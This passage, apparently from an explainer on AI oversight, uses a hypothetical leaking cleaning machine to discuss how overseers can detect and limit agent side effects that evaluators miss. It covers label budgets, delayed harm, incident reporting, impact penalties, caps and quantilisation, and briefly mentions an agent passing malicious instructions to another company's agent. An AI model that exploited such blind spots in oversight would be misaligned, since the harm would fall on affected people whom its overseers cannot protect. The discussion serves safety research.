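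Gao and colleagues treat the human label as the truth. An auditor who only rereads the log will record "no leak" like everyone else, so the audit has to include a new observation, such as opening the drain. An auditor who checks only the drain will still miss fumes in the flat next door.

### A few good labels and many cheap ones

Overseers can also use inspection results as training data, but they then have to divide their budget between a few inspections and many cheap judgements. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this trade-off with yes-or-no questions about text. A small language model supplied cheap labels, and a larger one, Llama-3-8B, trained first on those and then on correct labels, which cost ten times as much each.

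| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Combining cheap labels with correct ones helps at medium budgets, where the cheap labels teach the model the task roughly and the correct ones refine what it learned. A budget of 257 units, for example, buys about 130 correct labels and 1,200 cheap ones. With a smaller budget there are too few correct labels to learn from, and with a larger one the cheap labels are unnecessary. Showing the model two worked examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at no extra cost.

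Mallen and Belrose designed these methods for tasks that the model already implicitly knows how to do, so the labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. But if leaking and clean runs look identical to the model, it can learn only that 20% of solvent runs leak, not which ones, no matter how many correct labels it gets. It could use that rate to choose soap over solvent, but not to send a plumber to the right building.

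The cheap labels in the experiment were also right more often than chance, but an evaluator who has never heard of leaks would enter "no leak" every time. Training on that evaluator's labels first would probably teach the model an error that the inspections would then have to correct.

The later paper *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether each of that model's labels is right, and keeps only those most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, a 13-billion-parameter model reached 74.7% accuracy with unfiltered labels, 80.9% with filtered ones and 81.2% with correct ones. The filter learned from correct labels for other questions of the same format, and worked less well when the type of task changed. It also needs the error to leave some trace in the weak model's activations, and an unobserved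 leak would not leave one.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a way to combine expert labels with labels from language models while keeping the overall error below a chosen limit. Choosing between two language models for each article saved about 42% of the cost of expert labels, compared with 14% and 8% when each model was used alone. But the error limit is of little use if the experts can't see the side effect either.

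Sometimes no expert knows the whole answer, but several know part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses labels from specialists who can only rule options out. A plumber may not know what stained a ceiling but may be sure that it wasn't the drain. The paper shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from many such labels, and how to combine them with a few complete answers.

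### When the harm appears late

A leak today might stain the downstairs ceiling in a month. By then the machine will have done many more runs, some with solvent and some with soap, and the stain won't show which run caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback about side effects can be late or biased, and that either affects what the agent learns.

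Suppose the overseers divide the penalty of 40 equally among the 30 runs before the stain appeared. Each run then loses 1.33 points, whether it used solvent or soap. The difference in points between solvent and soap stays the same, so this one stain gives the machine no reason to change.

To learn more, overseers have to compare times or places with different amounts of solvent. They could alternate solvent and soap each week, but if stains take a week to appear, the damage from each solvent week will show up in a soap week, and overseers will attribute it to soap. Using solvent in some buildings and soap in others avoids this error, because the stain appears in the building with the leak. This requires several similar buildings, and each solvent run during the comparison loses 5 points.

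Simulating the outcome is faster than waiting for it, and it improved the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained, but their simulation included the products' features. If a simulated building leaves out the real building's drain, 10,000 runs could produce no leaks, and the overseers would only become more confident that solvent was safe. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that simulators are also built by designers, so they too fail to match the real environment in places.

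### Reports from the people affected

A tenant can complain about a stained ceiling without knowing that leaking solvent caused the stain. Such complaints can reveal side effects that neither the agent nor its overseers had thought of. Once overseers know that leaks are possible, they can buy a probe or start inspections.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies may be unable to detect some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, and that finding these harms depends entirely on reports from those affected. They cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the share could be quite different for side effects of agents.

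Anyone, including outsiders, can submit reports to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, two public collections of cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news for reports of harm. None of the three is specifically for incidents involving agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system for such incidents, in which agents could also report what they witness. In its example, an agent passes malicious code or instructions to another company's agent, and the first company never sees the result.

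Legal duties to report fall mainly on companies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier model developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A stained ceiling would probably not qualify under either law. A company can't report harm it has never heard about, so these deadlines do little to reveal side effects that only outsiders can see.

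*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from everyone a system affects and using them together to evaluate it. A single complaint about damp looks like ordinary bad plumbing. But if 2% of flats normally report damp in a year and 10% do in buildings with the cleaning machine, the difference is evidence against the machine. To make that comparison, someone has to know which buildings have one.

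Outsiders' reports miss many harms, because the person affected has to notice the harm, suspect an AI system and know where to report it. If half of people get past each step, one in eight harms leads to a report. In the July 2026 incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. Reports also take work to process, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises weighing their reliability against the resources needed to handle them. A channel open to everyone attracts more mistaken reports, but one only for companies would exclude individuals such as tenants.

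### Penalties that need no evaluator

Overseers can restrict an agent without knowing what harm it does. Krakovna and colleagues argue for an intrinsic penalty, which the agent calculates from its own options instead of learning from people. They expect it to be more robust and reliable than a learned penalty, whose quality depends on how varied the situations are in which people judge the agent and how well the agent generalises from them. They did not test the two penalties against each other.

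Their version is the bonus for keeping future tasks possible that the first section introduced:

bonus = β × the average of γ^N over all possible future tasks

N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a task from its current position, γ is slightly less than 1, and β sets the importance of future tasks. With γ = 0.99, a task ten steps away counts for 0.90 and an impossible task counts for 0. The full method gives credit for a task only if it would also have been possible under the baseline policy. Without this condition, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi cannot be used in future tasks.

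Krakovna and colleagues compared this bonus for future tasks with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting position. Both prevented the agent from breaking a vase. In another test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not restore the starting position by any route. The agent lost the simpler bonus whatever it did, so it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner. With the bonus for future tasks, it chose a push that left the box movable. In a larger puzzle with three possible side effects, calculating the bonus for future tasks exactly needed too much memory, but an approximate version reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1.

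An intrinsic penalty has an advantage over a learned one because it doesn't depend on an evaluator's false beliefs. But the future tasks consist of reaching states that the agent can represent. If the cleaning machine has no variable for leaks, it earns the same bonus whether or not a run causes a leak. An intrinsic penalty can therefore cover side effects that the evaluator misses, but not if the agent misses them too. A learned penalty can cover side effects that the agent misses if the evaluator detects them, as it did when the evaluator had a probe and the machine could see only the worn seal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the intrinsic penalty as a starting point for learning. The combination covers more side effects than either penalty alone, but still not those that both parties miss.

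### Limits that work without the missing variable

Another cautious rule is to take reversible actions first and delay the rest. The delay helps only if someone might learn something in the meantime. The agent may also be wrong about what it can reverse. For example, a machine that mops up its solvent restores everything it tracks, but doesn't repair the damage to the ceiling below.

Backups help because restoring one doesn't require anyone to know what changed. If a coding agent's build command quietly damages a file, restoring an earlier copy of the whole disk repairs it whether or not anyone noticed. Restoring the disk won't help if the command also sent the user's login key to a stranger. Backups take up storage, and restoring one erases any useful work done since it was made.

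Overseers can also cap something they can measure. Suppose they allow solvent in only 10 of every 100 runs. If it leaks in 20% of runs, the loss compared with soap is 50 points instead of 500. If it never leaks, the cap reduces performance by 270 points. Unlike inverse reward design, a cap applies even when nothing looks unfamiliar. But it limits the harm only if the harm grows with whatever the overseers cap. A cap on working hours would do little if the machine used more solvent per hour.

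Krakovna and colleagues also mention quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best-looking actions instead of always taking the best one. They object that it will still sometimes pick harmful actions. It will, but it can limit unseen harm without anyone knowing what the harm is. Suppose the machine starts from the habits of ordinary cleaners, who use solvent for 5% of jobs and soap for the rest. If each solvent job does 8 points of unseen damage, the cleaners average 0.4 points per job. The machine ranks these jobs by apparent value and picks at random from the top 10%. If solvent looks best, half of its picks use solvent, and the damage averages 4 points per job. A machine that always took the best-looking option would average 8.

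In general, picking from the top fraction q of a set of habits makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the average damage can rise by at most the same factor. This limit applies to any unseen harm, not just leaks. It requires a starting set of habits whose unseen harm people can tolerate. Long experience with human cleaners is some evidence of that, but there is no such record for a task that no person has ever done. The method also reduces the machine's performance, since half of its picks use soap even in a building where solvent is safe.
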